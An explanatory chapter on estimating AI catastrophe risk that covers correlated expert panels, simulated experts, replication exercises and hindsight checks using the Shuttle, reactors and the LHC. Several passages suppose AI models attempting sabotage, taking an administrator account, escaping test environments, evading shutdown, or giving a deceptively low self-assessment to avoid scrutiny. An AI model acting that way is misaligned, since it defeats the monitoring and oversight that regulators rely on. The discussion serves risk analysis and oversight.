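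About 20 questions would be reasonable for a panel of five, enough to identify experts whose ranges are much too narrow but not to rank the good ones. The regulator should publish the equal-weight result beside the weighted one. If they are 1 in 24 and 1 in 444, the fifth expert's low weight explains the whole difference. Before relying on the 1 in 444 estimate, the regulator should find out whether that expert's seed answers were wrong for reasons that also apply to the common cause.

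## Working out how much a small, like-minded group really knows

Four of the regulator's five experts put the probability of the common cause at 1 in 200 or lower. Suppose each of them had a 1 in 5 chance of wrongly giving such a low figure. If they worked independently, all four would be wrong only 1 time in 625. If they all relied on one report that had a 1 in 5 chance of being wrong, they would all be wrong 1 time in 5. The regulator would see the same agreement in both cases.

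Experts can share an error without copying each other if they used the same data, studied under the same teachers or found the same argument convincing. Good scores on seed questions do not rule this out, because Cooke's classical model scores each expert separately and, as Wilson and Farrow point out, assumes that the experts' judgements are independent.

### Counting correlated experts

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* experts estimate the same quantity. If that quantity is a small probability, it makes sense to use its logarithm, so that an estimate ten times too high counts as much as one ten times too low. The case assumes that the experts are right on average, that their errors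 all have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and that any two experts' errors have the same correlation ρ. When ρ is 0, one expert's error gives no information about another's, and when ρ is 1, they all make the same error.

The variance of the experts' average is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the result is

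[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²]/*n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*.

The average of *m* independent experts has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, which is the number of independent experts who would supply as much information as the correlated group:

*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

At ρ = 0.5, ten experts count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts, and a hundred count as 100/50.5, or just under 2. The effective number stays below 1/ρ however large the panel is.

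| Experts on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) say in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. When the correlation between experts is ρ = 0.5, an eleventh expert raises the effective number of experts from 1.82 to 1.83.

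Correlation also makes a panel look more certain than it should, because a shared error moves all the estimates together. The variance among the experts' estimates is, on average, only σ²(1 − ρ). An analyst who assumes independence therefore understates the variance of the average by a factor of [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/(1 − ρ), which is 6 for five experts at ρ = 0.5.

The five estimates of the common cause average 1 in 219 on a logarithmic scale. If the estimates are independent, a rough 95 percent interval runs from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 31. If they are correlated with ρ = 0.5, it runs from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 2, so the panel has hardly narrowed down the answer.

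### When the experts are not interchangeable

Real experts differ in accuracy, and some pairs are more alike than others. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, prove that the variance formula still holds on average across all possible panels of a given size from a pool of experts. Here σ² is the experts' average variance, and ρ is their average covariance divided by σ². The proof does not require normally distributed errors, the case Clemen and Winkler concentrated on.

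However, an average across panels hides large differences between them. Suppose a field has two schools of thought, with errors correlated at 0.8 within each school and uncorrelated between schools. Ten experts from one school count as 1.2 independent experts, while five from each count as 2.4.

When experts differ in accuracy, a simple average may also not be the best way to combine their estimates. Suppose two experts have error variances of 1 and 4, and their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.8. The best combination gives the more accurate expert a weight of 1.33 and the other a weight of −0.33, because the second expert's answer mostly helps to reveal the error they share. This reduces the variance to 0.8. But if the true correlation is 0.5, the same weights produce a variance of 1.33, which is worse than using the better expert alone. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When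 There Are Few Data* offers such estimation errors as one explanation for the good record of simple methods. With only a few seed questions, it is safer to keep simple weights and use ρ to widen the uncertainty.

A high effective number is not always a good sign, because it is a count of independent experts who are each only as accurate as the panel's members. Suppose the errors of ten experts each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. If each expert then makes additional, independent random mistakes that double the variance, the correlation falls to 0.25 and the effective number rises from 1.8 to 3.1. But the variance of their average also rises, from 0.55 to 0.65, so the average is less accurate.

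### Dependence in past elicitations

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu collect some high correlations between experts from earlier research. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages, the average correlation was 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures cannot be used directly in the formula, which requires correlations between errors. Two experts who always gave the right answer, for example, would agree perfectly without sharing any error.

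Diebold and colleagues estimated the correlation between forecasters' errors (ρ) using the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about 40 participants since 1990. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts looked, ρ was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Forty growth forecasters are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and forty inflation forecasters to 1.5 to 1.7. Some of this correlation comes from shocks that nobody could have foreseen, which push every forecast wrong in the same direction, so the figures probably overstate how many misconceptions the economists share.

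Structured panels are a closer comparison. In *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, Wilson (2017) examined a database of studies that used the classical model and found that correlations between experts were more common than correlations within one expert's answers to different questions. Of the 45 studies that Wilson and Farrow describe in detail, 93 percent had at least one pair of experts whose errors had a correlation above 0.67, and 73 percent had at least one pair with a correlation above 0.95.

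These percentages describe the most similar pair in each study, not the average pair. A panel of ten has 45 pairs, and with ten seed questions there is about an even chance that at least one pair has a correlation above 0.67, even if all ten experts are independent. Chance would rarely produce a correlation of 0.95, but a single very large error shared by two experts can.

The average correlation between experts is more useful. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) recorded only whether each expert's median was above or below the true value, then calculated how these records correlated between experts. The average correlation was 0.32 for five property investment managers and 0.55 for eight experts on how material released in a nuclear accident disperses. On 10 of the 23 seed questions for the nuclear accident panel, all eight medians were on the same side of the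 true value. If the experts had been independent and equally likely to guess high or low, this would have happened on fewer than 1 question in 100.

Kallen and Cooke rejected independence in about half of their panels, which they considered weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But they rejected it in 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 seed questions, and in only 1 of the 14 with fewer. The smaller sets of questions were probably too short to reveal the dependence.

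Whether modelling the dependence produces better answers is less clear. Wilson and Farrow compared four ways of combining estimates, two of which allow for correlation. One or the other of those two gave the best predictions in 60 to 75 percent of the studies, depending on the measure of error, but this would happen half the time by chance if all four methods were equally good. Wilson and Farrow also tested the methods on the same questions they had used to estimate the correlations, which favours the two methods that use them. When Kallen and Cooke applied one such method to the nuclear panel, it produced a distribution so narrow that its calibration score was 0.0001, compared with 0.15 when the experts were weighted equally.

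### Estimating the correlation, or bounding it

Diebold and colleagues' definition gives a simple way to estimate ρ. For each seed question, the analyst records each expert's error, for example the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's median to the true value. The analyst then multiplies the errors of every pair of experts, averages these products over all pairs and questions, and divides the result by the average squared error to get ρ. If the average product is 0.3 and the average squared error is 0.6, ρ is 0.5.

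The analyst should use the experts' raw errors rather than a standard correlation coefficient, which first subtracts each expert's average error. If every expert is too low by a factor of ten on every question, that subtraction removes the mistake they share.

Even 20 seed questions give only a rough estimate of ρ. If the true ρ for a panel of five is 0.5, the estimate will usually fall between about 0.3 and 0.7, or an effective number of experts between 2.3 and 1.3. Recording only whether each answer was too high or too low, as Kallen and Cooke did, understates the correlation. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.76, which would make the eight nuclear experts equivalent to 1.3 independent experts instead of 1.7.

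Without seed questions, the regulator can still ask how much of their evidence the experts share. Suppose each expert averages equally good observations, some seen by the whole panel and the rest only by that expert. In this simple case, ρ is the fraction of observations that are shared. If experts take 60 percent of their evidence from the same published tests, ρ is 0.6 and the effective number of experts cannot exceed 1.7. A shared method of interpreting the evidence would raise ρ further.

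Nobody has measured ρ for estimates of AI catastrophe, so any single value would be a judgement. The regulator can instead repeat the calculation for a range of values, such as 0.3 to 0.8. A panel of five would count as 2.3 independent experts if ρ is 0.3 and 1.2 if it is 0.8. A panel of a hundred would count as 3.3 and 1.2. Even if the regulator can defend only the claim that ρ is at least 0.3, it knows that no panel, however large, is worth more than 3.3 independent experts.

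### How AI experts could come to share an error

Many AI risk assessments draw on the same threat models, which describe who or what might cause harm and how. The cyber frameworks that Jackson and colleagues review, including the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue that SaferAI used, were built around human attackers and do not account for AI systems that attack autonomously. Analysts who all start from such a catalogue could overlook the same route to harm, and their agreement would provide no evidence about it.

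A few companies also hold much of the relevant evidence. Only a developer can see all of its models' internal use, monitoring records and near misses. Suppose five outside experts read the same selection of incidents from a developer, and it omits a case in which an AI model obtained an administrator account. All five will underestimate the common cause, however carefully they reason. Depending on the company for future access or income could also push their errors in the same direction.

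Published estimates are another source of shared error. The briefing material for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of them were 5 percent. A participant with no firm opinion could easily have settled near that number. When several participants do this, later readers may take the result as new support for 5 percent, and the next panel has one more estimate to anchor on.

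Experts' social circles can overlap too. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. This suggests that many of the experts had already heard the same arguments from the same people, though it doesn't show that either group was wrong.

### Private answers and outside experts

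Having experts make private estimates before a discussion limits deference, but it cannot remove errors they already had. Wilson and Farrow describe an experiment with the IDEA protocol in which the correlation between experts changed little after the discussion. In that experiment, at least, the discussion was not the main source of dependence.

Anonymity limits deference too, but it hides whether similar answers came from the same laboratory. A facilitator could keep the names secret but list each answer's sources, so that everyone can see when several answers rely on the same report.

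Such a list also helps the analyst. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how to combine opinions from experts whose information overlaps. Suppose ten experts each base half of their estimate on the same 100 cases and half on 100 private ones. Their ρ is 0.5, so averaging their conclusions is worth 1.8 independent experts. Together they have seen 1,100 different cases, while each expert has seen 200. Pooling the cases would be worth 5.5 experts, because it counts the shared cases once instead of giving them half of the weight. Experts should therefore exchange evidence freely and keep only their first estimates private. Afterwards they may agree closely, and the regulator should treat the result as one well-informed opinion, not ten.

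An expert from another field can add much more information than another specialist would. Ten AI specialists whose errors have a correlation ρ of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.22 independent specialists, and an eleventh would add only 0.003. A bank-fraud investigator whose errors are unrelated to theirs but have four times the variance would add 0.25, about 90 times as much, if the regulator weighted the estimates optimally.

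To get the full benefit, the analyst must give the investigator 17 percent of the weight rather than an equal share of 9 percent. For an outsider as accurate as each specialist, the best weight would be 45 percent. This is a strong argument for combining estimates within each school or profession first, then across them. But the argument fails if the outsider reads the specialists' summary and adopts their conclusions, or knows too little about the question to give a useful answer. Seed questions can help detect this lack of knowledge.

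### Putting opponents on the same panel

A regulator can also recruit people with opposing views and have them work out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and debating online and in video calls.

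At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. The sceptics had worked on the project for a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants for 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

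The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, and years without one would reassure the concerned group. Yet the participants expected the answer to one of their top cruxes to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

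The exercise was better at locating the disagreement than at reducing it. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups were closer on the probability of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent.

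The 22 participants provided much less evidence than 22 independent sources would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. If each group resembles one of the two schools described above, all 22 participants count as about 2.4 independent experts. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following well-informed peers can be reasonable, but it makes later agreement within the group weaker evidence.

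Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, the size of the gap does not show how divided the wider field is. Such an exercise is useful to the regulator because it identifies specific disagreements to investigate. The regulator should report the two estimates, 0.12 percent and 20 percent, separately. Their average, about 10 percent, would represent neither group and would hide the reasons for the disagreement.

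### Panels of simulated experts

In SaferAI's cyber study, replacing human experts with language models changed some estimates by more than a factor of ten, but the comparison cannot show whether the experts or the models were closer to the truth.

Giving a language model ten professional roles does not create ten independent experts. If the model accounts for 90 percent of the variance in the errors and the roles for only 10 percent, the correlation between the experts' errors, ρ, is 0.9. Ten simulated experts then count as 1.10 independent experts, and a hundred count as 1.11. A calculation that treated the roles as independent would still produce a narrower interval with every role added, and adding roles takes little effort.

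The regulator can measure this by giving simulated and human experts the same seed questions. The answers must be unpublished, because a language model may have learned published ones in training. The value of a simulated panel depends on how strongly its experts' errors correlate with the humans' errors, as well as with each other. If that correlation were low, the panel could add information in the way the fraud investigator does, even if it were less accurate. But the regulator cannot assume that it is low, because language models learn from human writing, including the published threat models and risk ratings that may mislead human experts.

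Using AI to estimate the risk from AI is also circular. Suppose the regulator asks model A how likely it is to attempt sabotage. A trustworthy model will probably give a low figure because that figure is true, but a model that intends sabotage may give the same figure to avoid scrutiny. When both kinds of model would answer alike, the answer is not evidence of which kind model A is, so it should not change the regulator's estimate.

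Asking a different company's model only reduces the problem, because developers use similar training methods and much of the same text. The circularity matters less for a question such as how many phishing emails a criminal group sends, which people can check against police data. Simulated experts are most useful for suggesting scenarios and objections, because human evaluators can judge these on their merits. If the regulator also uses the simulated experts' probabilities, it should publish the combined estimate with and without them.

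## Checking the whole analysis with second teams, hindsight and an allowance for error

Every expert on the regulator's panel, human or simulated, supplies numbers for a risk model that one team designed. If that team left out a branch of the event tree, better probabilities for the other branches will not correct the omission. The regulator can look for such faults by having other teams repeat the analysis and by comparing older estimates with what later happened. It can then add an allowance for faults that nobody finds.

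### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, the European Commission funded ASSURANCE, a large test of replication. Seven teams from six countries, including consultancies, research institutes and Britain's safety regulator, analysed the same plant, which stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. The plant had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and unloading points for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to their questions.

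In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared six teams' estimates of how often each of 11 agreed accidents would happen. For five of these accidents, the table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest before and after the coordinators gave every team the same basic inputs.

| Accident | First estimates, per year | Ratio at first | Ratio with common inputs |
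|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch ammonia pipe breaks | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 | 6 |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1 in 6.7 million to 1 in 270 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 170 | 1,400 | 620 |
| The refrigerated tank ruptures | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 million | 100 | 50 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 1 in 670 million to 1 in 4.3 million | 150 | 3,100 |

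Some of the disagreement had mundane causes. The teams assumed lengths between 10 and 1,000 metres for one pipeline. Some teams treated a pipe as always in use, while others allowed for the hours it stood idle. They took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database. For the 10-inch pipe, these inputs explained more than 80 percent of the disagreement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

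The truck's unloading arm was harder to assess. One team split the accident into four causes but found failure data for only one of them. It guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Analysts of AI risk will often lack data on the parts of an event too, and then splitting it more finely does not help.

Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that, apart from this case, common inputs had reduced the spread to one or two orders of magnitude. That somewhat overstates the reduction, since by their own figures the highest estimate was still more than 100 times the lowest for four of the 11 accidents. The spread grew for the truck's tank because one team's new figure was over 600 times its old one.

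Ambiguous wording also caused problems. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the whole tank vanished at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed a hole in 40 percent of the roof. Gaps in scientific knowledge mattered too, though in fewer places. When a ship's tank spills ammonia onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8 to 60 percent. For one set of weather conditions, their estimates of the distance to the edge of the lethal zone ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

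Differences this large would change decisions. A planner keeping houses out of the area where the annual risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000 would have drawn a circle with a radius of 125 metres using one team's analysis and 1,310 metres using another's.

All seven teams did identify the most important hazards, and the six that calculated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. This supports the view that a risk model's rankings are more reliable than its totals. The seventh team counted the barriers in front of each accident without estimating how strong they were, and its ranking looked completely different.

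A single team's error range is a poor guide to how much teams disagree with each other. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. With AI, readers usually see only one analysis, so they cannot tell how much a second team's estimate would have differed.

### What a replication on an AI system would need

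In a comparable exercise on an AI system, the coordinator would first fix one version of the model, its tools, its safeguards and the scale of its use, and define terms such as "serious attempt at sabotage" as exactly as the second round of ASSURANCE specified pipe lengths. Every team would need the same evidence, including the developer's confidential incident logs. The coordinator should not work for the developer, because the developer has a stake in which estimate looks typical.

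Working in three stages would show where the teams' disagreements come from. Each team would first search for hazards and build its own risk model. All the teams would then estimate the same list of scenarios, and finally repeat the calculation with the same inputs. Suppose one team's model includes the stolen administrator account and another's does not. Even with identical failure rates for the three safeguards, the first team would get an annual risk of about 1 in 900 and the second 1 in 10,000. Because the inputs are the same, the coordinator would know that the difference comes from the structure of the models.

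ASSURANCE could not show which team was closest to the truth, because nobody knew the true accident frequencies. An AI exercise could measure the teams' accuracy on some links. For example, the teams could also predict how many planted sabotage attempts the monitoring will miss next month, and the coordinator could score those predictions as seed questions.

Time is a bigger obstacle, because ASSURANCE took three years and a frontier model is out of date long before that. A regulator could ask for a smaller exercise lasting a few weeks, or run a long one on an older model and treat the result as evidence about the methods. Either way, it should choose teams with different training, such as reactor analysts, insurers and people who break into computer systems, because replication exposes only errors that the teams do not share.

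### What flights revealed about the Space Shuttle

Checking an estimate by hindsight requires an old estimate and a long record of what followed, and both exist for the Space Shuttle. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the January 1986 *Challenger* accident, compared opinions inside NASA about the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

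By the time of its 2009 risk assessment, NASA had lost two shuttles in 129 flights. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was less than one in a million at the managers' rate and 37 percent at the engineers'. Feynman was writing after the *Challenger* accident, so the engineers may have already raised their figures. A fairer test uses only the 104 flights after it, one of which ended in the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was about 1 in 1,000 at the managers' rate and 65 percent at the engineers'.

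The managers had relied heavily on earlier successes. On previous flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. One ring eroded a third of the way to the depth at which a test ring had failed, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong. An AI developer could repeat this mistake if its model unexpectedly attempted sabotage and the developer counted the blocked attempts as proof of good safeguards.

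Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compare formal estimates with a later reconstruction in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

| Estimate | Probability of losing the Shuttle per flight |
|---|---|
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| First limited PRA | 1 in 131 |
| Limited PRA of 1998 | 1 in 234 |
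| Versions of the full PRA | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 |
| Reconstruction of the first flight, made in 2011 | 1 in 12 |

In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a risk of 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59, which they considered highly consistent with the historical rate of 1 in 65. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model. The historical rate is also an average over years in which NASA changed the vehicles considerably.

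*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flying the Shuttle to recalculate the risk at earlier stages. It put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, a figure that Orr (2015) also quotes in an analysis of errors in the Shuttle's flight software. At that rate, NASA had only a 12 percent chance of completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident without a loss. NASA could not have detected the danger from those 24 successes alone, because they are consistent with a risk as high as about 1 in 9 per flight at the 95 percent level.

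The risk also did not fall steadily with experience. Hamlin found that it barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, it fell by about 40 percent with the redesign after *Challenger*, then rose by about 80 percent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the vehicle. It fell again by about 35 percent with the changes after *Columbia*.

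John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme, said in an interview quoted by the spaceflight news site collectSPACE that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. Benjamin and colleagues' work partly supports this. They removed the lessons of the two accidents from the model and estimated that a detailed PRA just before *Challenger* would have found about a fifth of the true risk, or 1 in 60 instead of 1 in 12. Even that figure would have been alarming. The NASA paper *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* traces the lack of such an analysis to the Apollo programme, when the agency stopped estimating risks because the disturbingly high results might worry the public.

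A PRA can also describe a safer rocket than the one being launched. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that analysts typically model a mature rocket, after tests and flights have removed many early faults, so new rockets fail much more often than predicted. Frontier AI developers replace their models so often that much of their experience is with new models, which are comparable to rockets on their early flights.

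### Which reactor accidents to count

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at an American commercial reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year. By 2014, according to Benjamin and colleagues, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents in which a core melted: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Other ways of counting give different answers.

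| What the analyst counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 4 times |
| Reactors that melted, including three at Fukushima | 5 | 15,000 | 6.7 times |
| The first two accidents only | 2 | 4,000 | 10 times |
| American plants only | 1 | about 4,000 | 5 times |
| Accidents of a kind the study had modelled | 1 | 15,000 | 1.3 times |

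The counts measure different things. The study assessed American reactors, so it is fair to object to including Chernobyl, a Soviet design with different physics. But the American record contains only one accident, and even if the prediction was right, there was an 18 percent chance of at least one by then. Counting all five melted reactors measures damage well, but treats the three at Fukushima as separate evidence even though one tsunami disabled them all. Ending the count after 4,000 reactor-years captures the early period, when plants were less safe, but overstates the rate if the analyst chose that date because an accident had just happened.

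The last row is the most favourable to the study. Benjamin and colleagues justify it by explaining that the study did not account for the poor control-room instruments that let operators at Three Mile Island misread the accident, and that operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses then left out. Only Fukushima came from a known type of risk, so the predicted rate for known risks was about right. This helps explain where the study went wrong, but it does not show that the total was accurate, because any estimate will look accurate if the analyst excludes the kinds of accident it left out.

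Even the worldwide count is weak evidence. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, there would still have been a 4 percent chance of three or more accidents. The record suggests that the study was too optimistic but doesn't show by how much.

AI regulators will face the same argument with even less data. They will have to decide whether an escape from a test environment counts as an incident, and whether a fault that affects ten thousand copies of a model counts as one incident or ten thousand. It would be better to write those rules before the next incident, while nobody knows who would benefit from each rule.

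### An allowance for a faulty argument

Both kinds of check show that a careful analysis can be wrong in ways its own error range does not include. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula for this problem. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a million gives the probability on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

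P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The first term is the report's estimate, times the chance that its argument holds. The second is the risk if the argument fails, times the chance that it fails. The argument fails here if any flaw means the report's estimate no longer applies.

Suppose the report estimates the risk at 1 in a million, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the risk in that case is 1 in 100. The case where the argument holds contributes 0.000001 × 0.999, or just under 1 in a million. The case where it fails contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and more than 90 percent of it comes from the possibility that the argument fails. Making the report's own estimate a thousand times smaller would lower the total only to about 10 in a million.

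The effect depends on how small the original estimate was. With the same two failure figures, the regulator's 1 in 10,000 would rise only to about 1.1 in 10,000. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure is far too low for current AI risk assessments, which rely on less settled science.

Ord and colleagues split the argument into three parts to make its reliability easier to judge. The theory is the general background, the model applies it to the case at hand, and the calculation produces the number. If calculation errors are independent of the rest,

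P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation is correct).

They found past failures of each kind. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory that left out heat from radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left a lithium-7 reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

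In the safeguard example, the theory might be that an AI's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. The model is the event tree, with or without the common cause, and the calculation is the multiplication. If reviewers give these parts a 95, 90 and 99 percent chance of being good enough, the argument has about an 85 percent chance of being sound. Nearly all the doubt is about the theory and the model, so checking the arithmetic would barely reduce it.

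Ord and colleagues looked for base rates of error. One statistical study suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, 1 to 2 percent of drug doses were wrong. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. None of these rates is quite the right one to use in the formula, because many errors don't change a paper's conclusion, and some serious flaws never lead to a retraction because nobody notices them.

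### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, critics feared it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Physicists had already dealt with a similar worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which some people thought could produce "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

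The main reassurance came from cosmic rays. Planets and stars have survived billions of years of collisions with these particles from space. There have been far more of these collisions than any laboratory could produce, often at higher energies than any collider reaches.

For the New York collider, one influential analysis used this idea to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument needed about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculated that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3 percent chance of failing. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, anyone left to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them.

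After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. The episode shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An analyst should expect both when choosing numbers for the failure term.

The LHC's safety case was stronger because it did not depend on a single line of reasoning. Giddings and Mangano's 2008 analysis, as Ord and colleagues describe it, had three stages:

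1. Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would decay almost at once.
2. If black holes did not decay, those made by cosmic rays should already have done damage, unless they quickly lost their electric charge and passed harmlessly through the Earth. Black holes that lose their charge but do not decay are hard to reconcile with known physics.
3. If such black holes existed anyway, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth in its natural lifetime or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

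Each stage matters only if the previous ones fail. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If the risk of disaster is then 1 in 100, the failure term is 1 in 100 million, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a single argument. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all three, such as a misunderstanding of gravity, the term rises to about 1 in 100,000. Adding a fourth argument that relies on the same view of gravity would barely reduce it, just as adding a safeguard barely helps if it can fail from the same cause as the others.

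Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The physics may support that figure if the argument is sound, but nobody can be that sure of an argument. If the chance of a flaw were only one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

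Ord and colleagues were not satisfied with the LHC's safety case. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the project, and counted the destruction of the Earth as 6.5 billion deaths. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the risk of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit. They thought it overconfident to assume this without further argument, and asked for an interdisciplinary group to study the failure terms. Their objection depends largely on whether it seems bold to claim that the risk is below 0.15 percent. A physicist might reply that most ways for the argument to be wrong would not make black holes dangerous, just as the flaw in the earlier analysis had not made strange matter dangerous.

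### If the failure terms are guesses

That exchange raises the obvious objection that the formula replaces a number experts calculated with one that depends on two numbers nobody can calculate. A critic or developer can therefore choose values high enough to stop any project or low enough to get it approved.

The table shows how much the choice matters for an AI estimate of 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that the argument fails | Risk if it fails: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
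|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 910 |
| 5 percent | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 200 |
| 20 percent | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 50 |

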